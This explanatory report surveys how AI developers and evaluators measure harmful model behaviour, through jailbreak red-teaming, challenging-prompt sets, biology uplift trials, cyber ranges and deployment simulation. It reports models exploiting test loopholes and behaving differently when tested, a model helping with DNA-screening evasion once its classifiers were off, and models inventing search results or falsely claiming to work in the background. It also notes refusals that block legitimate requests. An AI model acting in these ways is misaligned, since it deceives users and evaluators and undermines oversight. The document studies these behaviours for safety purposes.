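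In red teaming, the attacker reads each answer and adjusts the next attempt. This finds weaknesses that a fixed list misses, but the result depends on how long the attacker keeps trying. OpenAI deals with this by setting a budget of *n* attempts and counting the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If each attempt independently has a chance *f* of working, then

*chance of withstanding n attempts = (1 − f)ⁿ*

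If *f* is 0.5%, the model withstands a single attempt 99.5% of the time, 100 attempts 61% of the time, and 500 attempts 8% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so they may do better than the formula predicts.

OpenAI uses production traffic for its "Challenging Prompts" evaluations. It built this set because recent models had passed so much of its older Standard set that the scores no longer showed much progress. The new conversations represent difficult examples from real use, and OpenAI chose cases in which its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. It tests the model alone, without the classifiers and other safeguards used in the released product.

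OpenAI has extended the approach to conversations about self-harm and violence in which no single message reveals what the user intends, so the model has to recognize the danger from the whole exchange. When the model can act through other software, the grader judges its actions as well as its final reply. A separate set of tests covers users under 18, for whom OpenAI has stricter rules on subjects such as eating disorders and emotional reliance.

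Prompts drawn from past failures are realistic, and they show whether a developer has repaired known faults. But the set includes only failures that somebody noticed, and choosing prompts because a model failed on them distorts the scores. Suppose a model has a million conversations. In 1,000 of them, the request is hard and the model fails half the time. In the rest, it fails once in a thousand. It will fail about 1,500 times in total, or 0.15% of the time. If staff collect all 1,500 failures and run the same model on them again, it will fail on only about 250, or 17%, because many of the original failures were chance errors on requests the model usually handles well.

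The 17% rate is more than a hundred times the true rate in traffic. If the developer compared a new model with the original record, a model exactly as safe as the old one would seem to have fixed 83% of the old one's faults. Running the old model again on the same prompts corrects this error, but the prompts still test only the old model's weak points, so a new model with different weak points would look safer than it is.

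### What the late-2026 system cards contain

OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card on September 3, 2026, and later added an appendix on two related models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The table gives the share of the fixed jailbreak prompts that each model refused. GPT-5.6 Sol is from the previous generation.

| Type of request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
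| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% | 73.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% | 73.0% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% | 77.0% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% | 89.3% |
| Cyberattacks | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% | 87.5% |

OpenAI explains that low scores for older models are expected, because the attackers had designed the prompts to defeat them. The test also leaves out the released product's classifiers. The first column therefore does not mean that GPT-5.6 Sol helped 94% of the people who asked it for dangerous biology. The improvement on these prompts is too large for chance to explain. On severe biology, OpenAI's 95% interval is 96.8% to 99.5% for Astra and 7.4% to 13.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

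The interval reflects only the random variation from sampling prompts like these, so it does not account for kinds of attack that nobody has thought of.

High refusal rates can also come from excessive caution. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. To check for this, OpenAI plots each model's safe handling of harmful requests against its helpfulness on harmless ones. Astra did better on both than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models, and it added fewer judgmental caveats. This is stronger evidence of progress than refusals alone, because making a model refuse more would not make it more helpful on harmless requests.

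How a test awards points can affect a model's score as much as what the model does. In HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, the grader checks for details listed in a rubric. GPT-6 Sol's answers were about 45% shorter than its predecessor's, and the score fell from 57.0 to 53.2 even after an adjustment for length. OpenAI attributes the fall to the details that short answers leave out. The score doesn't show whether patients are worse off without those details or more likely to read and follow a short answer. OpenAI also had to correct Astra's HealthBench figures nearly three weeks after publishing them because it had set up the test wrongly.

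OpenAI repeats these tests even for modest updates. Its October 7 card, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), again covers challenging prompts, users under 18, jailbreaks and health, 15 days after the appendix on the same two models. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. The blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's summary, which says the company saw regressions in jailbreak resistance in its tests and then adjusted the point at which both models refuse high-risk requests. Mowshowitz welcomes the plain reporting but says the change only partly fixed the problem.

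### Fraud in several steps

Fraudsters seldom get everything they need from one request to a model, because they have to choose a victim, invent a story, write the messages and answer the victim's doubts. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, built tests for this kind of work. *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* describes AISI's tasks, which run over many exchanges and cover romance scams, impersonating a chief executive, and identity theft. Each crime has three versions, in which the user is a person without technical skills, a technically skilled person or an organized group.

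AISI developed the grading criteria with law-enforcement experts. One scale, actionability, measures whether a fraudster could use the output directly. The other, information access, measures whether the model gathered relevant information more effectively than a basic web search. Information access is a rough measure of uplift, although graders rate only the text and nobody observes a fraudster using it.

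The institute ran more than 20,000 evaluations on 14 text models. Of the responses, 88.5% scored low on actionability and 67.5% scored low on information access. Only 5% to 7% looked ready to use or showed specialized insight, and almost all of these came from open-weight models with weakened or removed safety training. Larger models, newer models, and models with web search or extended reasoning were not consistently more helpful to fraudsters. Splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking parts got more help than asking openly, but still not much.

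AISI concluded that text models give limited practical help with fraud. This is a fair summary of the average response, but a fraudster can choose the most helpful model. If 13 of the 14 models refused every request and the last helped with every one, a fraudster could get full help even though only 7% of responses were harmful. So the results are better evidence that the well-guarded models' safety training works in these scenarios than of how much fraud AI makes possible. The study also left out generated voices, images and video, which many newer frauds rely on.

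### The same answer for different users

The fraud tasks vary who the user is, but most tests of harmful outputs don't specify a user. If someone asks how to pay off a credit card quickly, a model might recommend putting every spare dollar toward the debt. This may be good advice for a healthy person with a steady salary, but someone with a chronic illness, irregular work and no savings could follow it and be unable to pay for medicine the next month.

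*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much an answer's safety grade changes when the grader has information about the user. The researchers took common questions about health and money, modeled on Reddit posts, and collected answers from GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability. Another model, OpenAI's o3, graded each answer twice on a scale from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without any information about the user and once with the client's profile.

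Without a profile, the answers scored about 5 (safe). For clients with low vulnerability, they scored 5 to 6. For clients with medium vulnerability, the score stayed about the same on financial questions but fell to about 4 on health questions. For highly vulnerable clients, the same answers scored about 3 (somewhat unsafe) in both subjects and for all three models.

In a second experiment, the researchers tested whether users could prevent some of this by describing their situation. They added one, three or five facts about the client to the question, but this did not close the gap, whether they used the facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety or those that ordinary users said they would be most likely to mention.

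The exact numbers deserve little weight. The grader was a model, the researchers did not check its grades against human experts' grades, and they acknowledge that the size of the effect depends on their instructions to it. They had also asked the professionals to give the highly vulnerable clients several problems at once, so some fall in the score is unsurprising. But scores for the least vulnerable clients were at least as high as those for the anonymous user, so the grader was not simply stricter whenever it had a profile. The direction of the result is therefore believable, and it means that a developer who tests for an average user will overestimate how safe the model is for the people most easily hurt. In the product *N × p × q × s × c*, the same output can have quite different values of *q* and *s* for different readers.

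### Why a score is not a rate of harm

Researchers use the term *evaluation gap* for the difference between how a model performs in tests and what it does in the world. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) states that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models more often distinguish tests from real use (evaluation awareness) and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. Of these two problems, evaluation awareness affects forecasts more directly, but test scores would differ from rates of harm even if models never noticed they were being tested.

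OpenAI writes that error rates on its Challenging Prompts do not represent average production traffic, and the invented example above shows how large the difference can be. To turn such a score into a rate of harmful outputs, a developer would need to know how often users send each kind of prompt. A test set does not contain that information, because its authors chose how many prompts of each kind to include.

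Easy tests can miss both remaining failures and differences between models. If a model gives no unsafe answers to 300 independent prompts, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1% at 95% confidence, because a model that fails once in a hundred would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. If users send a million such requests, a 1% rate means 10,000 unsafe answers. When two models both have perfect scores, the test can't show which is safer. OpenAI has retired two tests of prompt injection, in which a third party uses text to try to redirect the model, because recent models scored at or near the maximum.

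A model can also do well because it has seen the material before. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model of that name scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test in which models write attacks on known software flaws. GPT-6 Sol scored 81.7%. OpenAI suspects that exposure to the historical flaws inflated these results, so it built a version using flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. GPT-6 Sol's best success rate on that version was 5.5%. The newer flaws may also be harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole difference. Even so, the 81.7% score would have greatly overestimated how many new flaws GPT-6 Sol could exploit.

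Even a new and difficult test is run under conditions the testers choose. AISI tests hacking in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. AISI then spent five months working with the security firm SpecterOps to build a much harder range called Zero Energy. The designers gave it stronger security controls and did not plant a route for an attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke in on every completed run without human help, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

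*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra had 11 successful runs. The newer model's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for the older one. With 12 successes in 12 runs, we can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on the test network was at least 78%.

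A model's success rate on the range doesn't measure its success rate against real companies, because three conditions made the attack easier: AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI has also written that its ranges lack defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts, so a model can succeed even if its attack is easy to detect. Nobody has measured either rate, but suppose that a criminal gets past the safeguards in one attempt out of a hundred, and that defenders stop nine of every ten attacks that remain. A model that always succeeds on the range would then succeed in one attempt out of a thousand.

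Testing a model without its safeguards is still useful because someone may find a way around them, and a developer deciding how strong to make them needs to know what the model could do without them. AISI said the results support OpenAI's rating of both models as Critical in cybersecurity. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) says the test shows a big jump in capability, but not that a user of the public version could break into a real company. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the range to remain a useful test for a lot longer.

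### Failures that ordinary traffic hides

Output tests can find problems that watching real users would miss. If one conversation in ten million contains a serious request for help with a biological weapon, a random sample of 100,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of including even one. A tester can put 300 such requests to the model in an afternoon. The resulting score doesn't measure how common the requests are, but when the harm is this severe, a developer needs to know what the model would do the first time somebody asks.

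During a test, one safeguard can also hide the failure of another. SecureBio, an independent evaluator of biological risks, gives an example in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). One of its tests asks the model for help in evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In every version with the full production safeguards, the surrounding system blocked all these requests. When SecureBio tested a version with the biological classifiers switched off, the model itself refused only 2.1% of them. Earlier pre-release models had refused 100% under the same conditions.

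After release, the product's traffic would have shown only refusals on this task as long as the classifiers worked. SecureBio points out that attackers might bypass the classifiers or a developer might switch them off for trusted customers, so the model's own refusals matter. It sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on October 30 and received updated versions a week later. With the classifiers off, the updated model refused every request in the test. OpenAI released the product to the public on November 17.

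The repair was quick, but the evidence that it worked comes from the same benchmark that revealed the problem. By then OpenAI knew which task SecureBio was using, so a perfect score shows that the model now refuses that task but is weaker evidence that it refuses related ones. Testing related tasks would require requests that OpenAI had not seen.

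## Running trials with people to see what difference the model makes

Refusal rates and test scores measure what a model writes. To find out whether the model helps people do more, researchers give it to some people and not to others.

In a controlled trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to two groups. Both groups get the same task, the same time limit and access to the internet, and one also gets the model. Experts then score the results without knowing who had the model. If people chose their own group, those who picked the model might be more skilled or more determined. Random assignment evens out such differences when the groups are large, so researchers can attribute the remaining difference in scores to the model. Investigators who infer uplift from attackers they have caught lack this comparison, because they can't see how the same attackers would have done without the model.

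Researchers usually call the result of such a trial "uplift", but they use the word for several quantities. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word does not specify a study's design, what the study estimated, or the direction of the effect.

### Uplift as a number

In an invented trial, 100 people attempt a task with the model and 100 without it. With the model 30 succeed, and without it 20. Uplift can be a difference or a ratio:

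*difference = success rate with the model − success rate without it = 30% − 20% = 10 points*

*ratio U = success rate with the model ÷ success rate without it = 30% ÷ 20% = 1.5*

Another 200 volunteers would have produced somewhat different numbers. The standard error measures how much the difference varies by chance from one such trial to the next:

*standard error = √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 100 + 0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 100) = 0.061, or 6.1 points*

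The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the result, so it runs from about −2 to 22 points. The result is consistent with the model having no effect or doubling the success rate. A developer could truthfully report "no statistically significant difference", and many readers would wrongly take this as evidence that the model is safe.

A trial's power is the chance that it detects a real effect. If the true success rates were exactly 30% and 20%, a trial of this size would find a significant difference only about 37% of the time. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, by researchers at MIT, recommends a power of at least 95%, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. Reaching 95% in the example would take about 480 people in each group. The paper also recommends that researchers state in advance the largest effect they would consider harmless, and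 call a model safe only if the data rule out anything larger. If that limit were 15 percentage points, the invented trial would fail this test.

The difference and the ratio can rank models differently. A model that raises success from 1% to 5% has a ratio of 5, and one that raises it from 40% to 80% has a ratio of 2. But if a thousand people try, the first model adds 40 successes and the second adds 400. The MIT team prefers the ratio because it is easy to understand and has no units. When nobody in the control group succeeds, the ratio is infinite, and the team treats this as a warning that the model has made a new kind of harm possible. In a small trial the warning may be false, because even if none of ten people succeed without the model, their true success rate could be as high as 26%.

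The ratio also gives an estimate of *c*, the share of the harm that would not have happened without the model. Of the 30 successes with the model in the example, about 20 would have happened anyway, so *c* is one third. In general, *c* = 1 − 1/*U*. But everyone in a trial has to attempt the task, so the estimate leaves out any harm from people who would never have tried without a model.

### The first biology trials

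Of the nine public studies that the MIT team lists, eight concern biological, chemical or similar weapons and one concerns cyberattacks. Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a real weapon or carry out a real attack, so the volunteers write plans, answer questions or practice with harmless substitutes.

RAND, a US research organization, ran one of the first trials, using models from the summer of 2023 (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). Teams of three played attackers and had seven weeks to write a plan. Four teams had only the internet, and eight had the internet and one of two language models. Experts in biology and security scored each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Plans written without a model averaged 3.52, and plans written with one averaged 3.30. The p-value was 0.64, which means that if the models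 made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least this large in 64% of such trials. None of the plans was good enough to carry out.

Mouton and his colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack. Their published statistics imply a 95% interval of about −1.2 to +0.8 points for the effect of having a model, so a modest benefit remained possible. The teams also differed greatly in skill. Two extra teams that had a model but little knowledge of biology or language models scored only 2.12 and 1.25. Another extra team, whose members were skilled at getting around safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15. They had relied mostly on careful reading of scientific papers, and fewer experts scored their plan. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* about this trial and another recent one, argued that both were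 too limited to be conclusive. That is a fair judgment, since the main comparison had only 12 teams and they differed so much.

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024) reported a larger trial. OpenAI recruited 50 students and 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience. Everyone could use the internet, and a random half of each group also had GPT-4. Each person worked alone on five research tasks for up to five hours, and blinded experts graded the answers on a 10-point scale. With GPT-4, accuracy was 0.88 points higher among the biologists and 0.25 points higher among the students.

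OpenAI called the effect "at most a mild uplift" and not statistically significant. The lack of significance depended on a correction for multiple comparisons. OpenAI had compared several measures on each task for both groups, and at the usual 5% threshold, one in 20 comparisons between things that don't differ will on average look significant by chance. OpenAI therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. In a footnote, OpenAI adds that the difference would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy.

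OpenAI itself warned that such statistical methods protect mainly against false alarms, while a missed danger may do much more harm here. The MIT team recommends publishing results both with and without the correction, and registering the planned analysis beforehand so that nobody can choose it after seeing the data. OpenAI also pointed out that nobody knows how many points of extra accuracy would be dangerous, and neither step solves that problem. Step-by-step information on biological threats was easier to find online than OpenAI's staff had expected. Since such attacks are nonetheless rare, they suspected that a lack of laboratory access and practical expertise was the bigger obstacle.

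### Anthropic's thresholds

In 2025, Anthropic ran a trial to inform a release decision. It asked groups of 8 to 10 outside contractors to spend up to two days writing a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic's threat analysis suggested that the model would create significant additional risk if the groups using it scored at least 5 times as high as the group without it, and that the risk would stay acceptable if they scored at most 2.8 times as high.

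The control group scored 25% on average, the group with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 42% (1.70 times the control group's score), and the group with Claude Opus 4 scored 63% (2.53 times). Every plan contained at least one critical failure. Opus 4's ratio was below the threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic decided that it was too close to rule out dangerous uplift and released the model with stricter safeguards, which it calls AI Safety Level 3.

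The caution was reasonable, because a ratio from such small groups is unstable. If the control group had averaged 20% instead of 25%, the ratio for Opus 4 would have been 3.15, above the threshold. The ratio also depends on the rubric. Anthropic first reported a ratio of 2.1 for the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, but it was 1.53 after Deloitte updated the rubric. That change is about two thirds as large as the gap between the ratios for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.

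The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a comparable trial for only one of seven companies, Anthropic. It listed none for OpenAI, whose GPT-4 trial was by then a year and a half old. OpenAI had found the trial expensive, partly because of the security it required. It had also deliberately kept the number of participants low, because participants learn where to find dangerous information. A more precise result requires more participants, which increases this risk.

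### From the written plan to the laboratory

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) acknowledges that written plans are imperfect substitutes for real attacks. They leave out access to materials, the attacker's persistence, and tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that is hard to put into words. A 2024 pilot with eight people tested basic laboratory work. Anthropic saw no uplift, but even the participants with only the internet did surprisingly well, which left little room for improvement. Anthropic then co-sponsored a much larger trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

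*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks, the participants worked without human guidance on harmless tasks that together represent the steps of producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to a group that could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools on their devices. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

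Four of the 77 people with models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have done anything from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6. The team had planned for success rates of 40.4% with models and 18.8% without, and the experts and forecasters it surveyed had predicted 27% and 12%. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success (successes divided by failures).

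Other measures suggest some benefit. In the task of keeping cells alive and growing, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The team also divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. A statistical model that pooled all the tasks estimated the ratio of success with models to success without at about 1.4 for a typical task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this pooled analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the comparison they registered in advance.

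*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, found much larger effects on work done entirely at a computer. Novices worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. With models, their accuracy rose from about 5% to just over 17%. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, but the interval it gives for that figure is for an odds ratio, and the ratio of the two accuracies is about 3.4. On three of the four sets with an expert comparison, novices with models did better than experts who had only the internet.

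Only ten people without a scientific background answered the written questions, alternating between working with and without models. Alternating cancels out differences in ability, but ten people are a small sample for generalizing about novices. Most were staff paid by the hour, with no reward for correct answers. The researchers point out that this gave these participants no reason to cheat, but it also gave them little reason to persist with a hard question when they had no model to help.

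The table shows how the ratios differ between trials.

| Trial | Models | What participants produced | Ratio *U* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | Two models from 2023 | Plans | 0.94 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | Written answers | 1.15 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Plans | 2.53 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Several models from 2025 | Answers and computer code | about 3.4 |
| Hong and colleagues | Several models from 2025 | Laboratory work | 0.79 |

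The MIT team calculated the first two ratios from average scores on scales that start at 1, so their exact size means little. A rise from 2 to 4 on a scale of 1 to 9 is a ratio of 2, but if the same scale ran from 0 to 8, the rise would be from 1 to 3, a ratio of 3. Even so, the newer models clearly helped more with written work than the older ones did, but the laboratory result does not fit that pattern.

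One possible reason is that laboratory success is rarer and so harder to measure. For example, if a model raised the share of novices with correct instructions from 20% to 60%, and one in ten of those with correct instructions could carry them out by hand, laboratory success would rise from 2% to 6%. The model would triple success both on paper and in the laboratory, but two groups of 75 people, one without the model and one with it, would average 1.5 and 4.5 laboratory successes, too few to distinguish the difference from chance.

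Models may also help less in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues point out that experts write benchmark questions using the right technical terms, while novices may not know what to ask and may not notice when an answer is wrong. Both groups in their trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because people learn manual skills better by watching. Over the eight weeks, participants with models came to see them as less helpful, while those without models became more convinced that they were missing something useful.

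*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) disputes some commentators' view that the trial proved tacit knowledge protects against novices. A team from SecureBio and RAND reread the participants' conversations and notebooks, and looked at a task that began with choosing the right materials, which a person can do entirely at a computer. In the original records, 56 participants in the model group had made a correct choice, but many of them had requested several materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used a combination and method that could have worked. Twelve finished the task, which is 41% of the 29 but only 21% of the 56, and the lower rate had made lack of manual skill look like the main obstacle.

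The models had often given bad advice at this stage. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and cope better with poorly written prompts, so they think a new trial might find more uplift. The 41% may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people who chose their materials carefully may also have worked more carefully at the bench. But the reanalysis still makes the trial's result less reassuring, because developers can correct wrong advice more easily than they can teach manual skill through text.

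The MIT team proposes checking how well results on safe tasks predict results on similar safe tasks before drawing conclusions about dangerous ones. It gives an *R²* above 0.25 as an example of strong enough prediction, which means that one task's results explain more than a quarter of the variation in another's but could leave almost three quarters unexplained.

### How the design affects the answer

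A trial's result depends on what the control group may use. The internet without AI was a natural choice in 2023, but search engines now put AI answers at the top of their results, and Hong's team had to block them. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that instead compared novices using the company's model, Beam, with novices using a rival model, Kimi K3, to judge what Beam's release would add to the existing risk. The result was not statistically significant. A baseline that includes rivals' models would also hide any help that both models gave equally.

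Participants' skill matters too. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from a model than complete novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The biologists in OpenAI's 2024 trial did gain more than the students, but they also had a special version of GPT-4 that answered dangerous questions directly. The students had the ordinary version and spent time trying to get past its refusals, so the trial cannot separate the effect of expertise from the effect of the safeguards.

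In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) precisely defined who counted as a non-expert in a study of an Amazon model. For biological weapons, for example, participants had to have taken at least one relevant college-level course but not completed a degree in the field. One group wrote a plan with the model from the start, and a second wrote one without it. A third group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. This let the team estimate separately how much the model helped people create a plan and how much it helped them improve one. The study covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons.

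Nobody revised a plan without the model, so some of the gain from revising may have come from the extra time. People often improve a plan when they get another day to work on it.

Developers also have to decide whether to remove the safeguards, as Anthropic did, or leave them on, as ordinary users find them. In RAND's trial, one of the two models refused many detailed questions, which may partly explain the lack of uplift. Zhang and colleagues left the safeguards on and report that 89.6% of participants with models did not indicate any difficulty getting past them. This is a weaker finding than a measured refusal rate, because people may not mention a refusal they easily got around. A trial with three groups (internet only, guarded model, unguarded model) would measure both the model's uplift and how much of it the safeguards remove.

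Zhang's team also compared the novices with models working alone, a condition that the MIT team recommends for every uplift study. On a molecular biology test, the novices with models scored 25% and models alone scored 49%. The novices often failed to get the best available answers from the models, or did not trust them. A trial with inexperienced users can therefore underestimate how much the same model would help more skilled users.

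By the time researchers publish a trial, developers have usually replaced the models in it. OpenAI released GPT-5 two weeks before the laboratory trial ended in August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published their results the following February. To keep up, the MIT team suggests predicting uplift from benchmark scores:

*U ≈ β₁ × score on benchmark 1 + β₂ × score on benchmark 2 + …*

Researchers would estimate the weights β from past trials, and run a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. So far they have little data for this. Of the nine studies on the MIT team's list, four report no figure for uplift, and the rest used different tasks and scoring. The laboratory trial also suggests that high benchmark scores can be a poor guide to what novices achieve in hands-on work.

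### Loneliness and dependence

Trials can also look for harms that nobody intends. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran to study how ChatGPT affects people's emotional well-being, together with an analysis of live traffic. For the traffic analysis, the team used automatic tools to search more than 3 million conversations for affective cues, or signs that a conversation has become emotional. The team also surveyed more than 4,000 users about how they saw ChatGPT. A small number of users produced a disproportionate share of the affective cues, so an average over all users doesn't describe those most involved well.

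*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial in which 981 people used ChatGPT and exchanged more than 300,000 messages, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned people to type or to talk with a chatbot that had either a neutral voice or a more engaging one. They also varied whether people talked about personal matters, impersonal ones or anything they liked. The paper reports the effects on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

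At first, participants who talked to ChatGPT by voice seemed less lonely and less dependent on it than those who typed, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Participants who had personal conversations tended to be slightly lonelier but somewhat less dependent than those who had open-ended ones. Across all versions, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it, and to spend less time with other people. Phang and colleagues found that the effect of voice also depended on a person's emotional state at the start.

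The trial doesn't show whether heavy use causes loneliness. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic at random, but participants decided how long to talk. Heavy use may make people lonelier, lonely people may talk to ChatGPT more, or both may be true. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign the amount of use at random, for example by giving some people a daily limit.

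Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it compares versions of a chatbot and cannot show whether people would have been less lonely without one. The answer may also depend on whether time with the chatbot replaces time with friends or time alone. A control group that went without chatbots for a month would help, although it would be hard to keep people in that group from using them.

A four-week trial would also miss most harm of this kind that develops slowly. Somebody might become attached to a chatbot over half a year, gradually stop calling friends, and notice the loss only when the company changes the model. Researchers can estimate how common emotional reliance is from live traffic, which includes people who have used a chatbot for years, but the logs contain little about the rest of those people's lives. To connect chatbot use with the rest of users' lives, researchers would need to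 follow consenting users for much longer than four weeks and ask them regularly about their friendships, sleep and mood.

Even a longer trial of the same size would probably miss the most serious cases. If regular use led to a severe mental health crisis in one user out of 10,000, a trial with 981 people would have about a 9% chance of including at least one such case. At the same rate, 100 million users would have 10,000 crises.

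## Forecasting how often a new model will misbehave

A trial with a thousand people cannot measure a harm that affects one user in 10,000, but developers keep records of far more conversations. OpenAI has begun using these records to make forecasts, with a method it calls *deployment simulation*. Before releasing a model, it has the model answer messages that real users sent to an earlier one, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and compares its forecasts with what happened after release.

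### Replaying old conversations with a new model

Suppose a user asked ChatGPT for the populations of three towns, got an answer, and then asked which town had grown fastest. The researchers keep the conversation up to the second question, delete the old model's reply to it, and have the unreleased model write a new one. The whole procedure has five steps:

1. Staff pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. They keep everything up to the chosen message and drop the rest.
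2. The new model writes the next reply, under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet.
4. Staff add any new kinds to the list, freeze the grader's instructions for each kind, and count the cases. The share of replies that the grader marks is the forecast.
5. After release, staff run the same graders on real traffic and compare the two rates.

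The team freezes the grader's instructions because a grader that became stricter between steps 4 and 5 would make an accurate forecast look too low. But using the same grader twice means the team is forecasting how often the grader will flag misbehavior, which may differ from how often the model misbehaves.

The main problem with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts is that staff choose them because earlier models handled them badly, so the rate of bad replies to them has to be converted to estimate the rate after release. Random sampling removes this problem. If 30 of 100,000 randomly chosen messages get a bad reply from the new model, the estimated rate after release is 30 per 100,000. Random sampling also covers kinds of misbehavior that nobody has written a test for.

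The simulation covers only one reply. In a real conversation, the new model's earlier replies might have changed what the user said next, or the user might have reacted to its answer in a way that made the following one worse. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026: about 700,000 with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were "Thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. An automatic process removed account identifiers and personal information before the analysis. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and the API,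 so it would miss fraud attempted through the API.

A GPT-5 grader looked for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed or unsafe content, such as hate, help with violent crime, or encouragement to depend emotionally on the chatbot. The other nine were forms of misalignment, in which the model deceives the user or games its task. For example, it might invent a web search result or falsely say it is working in the background.

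### How the forecasts turned out

The team publicly registered its hypotheses and its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were entirely retrospective.

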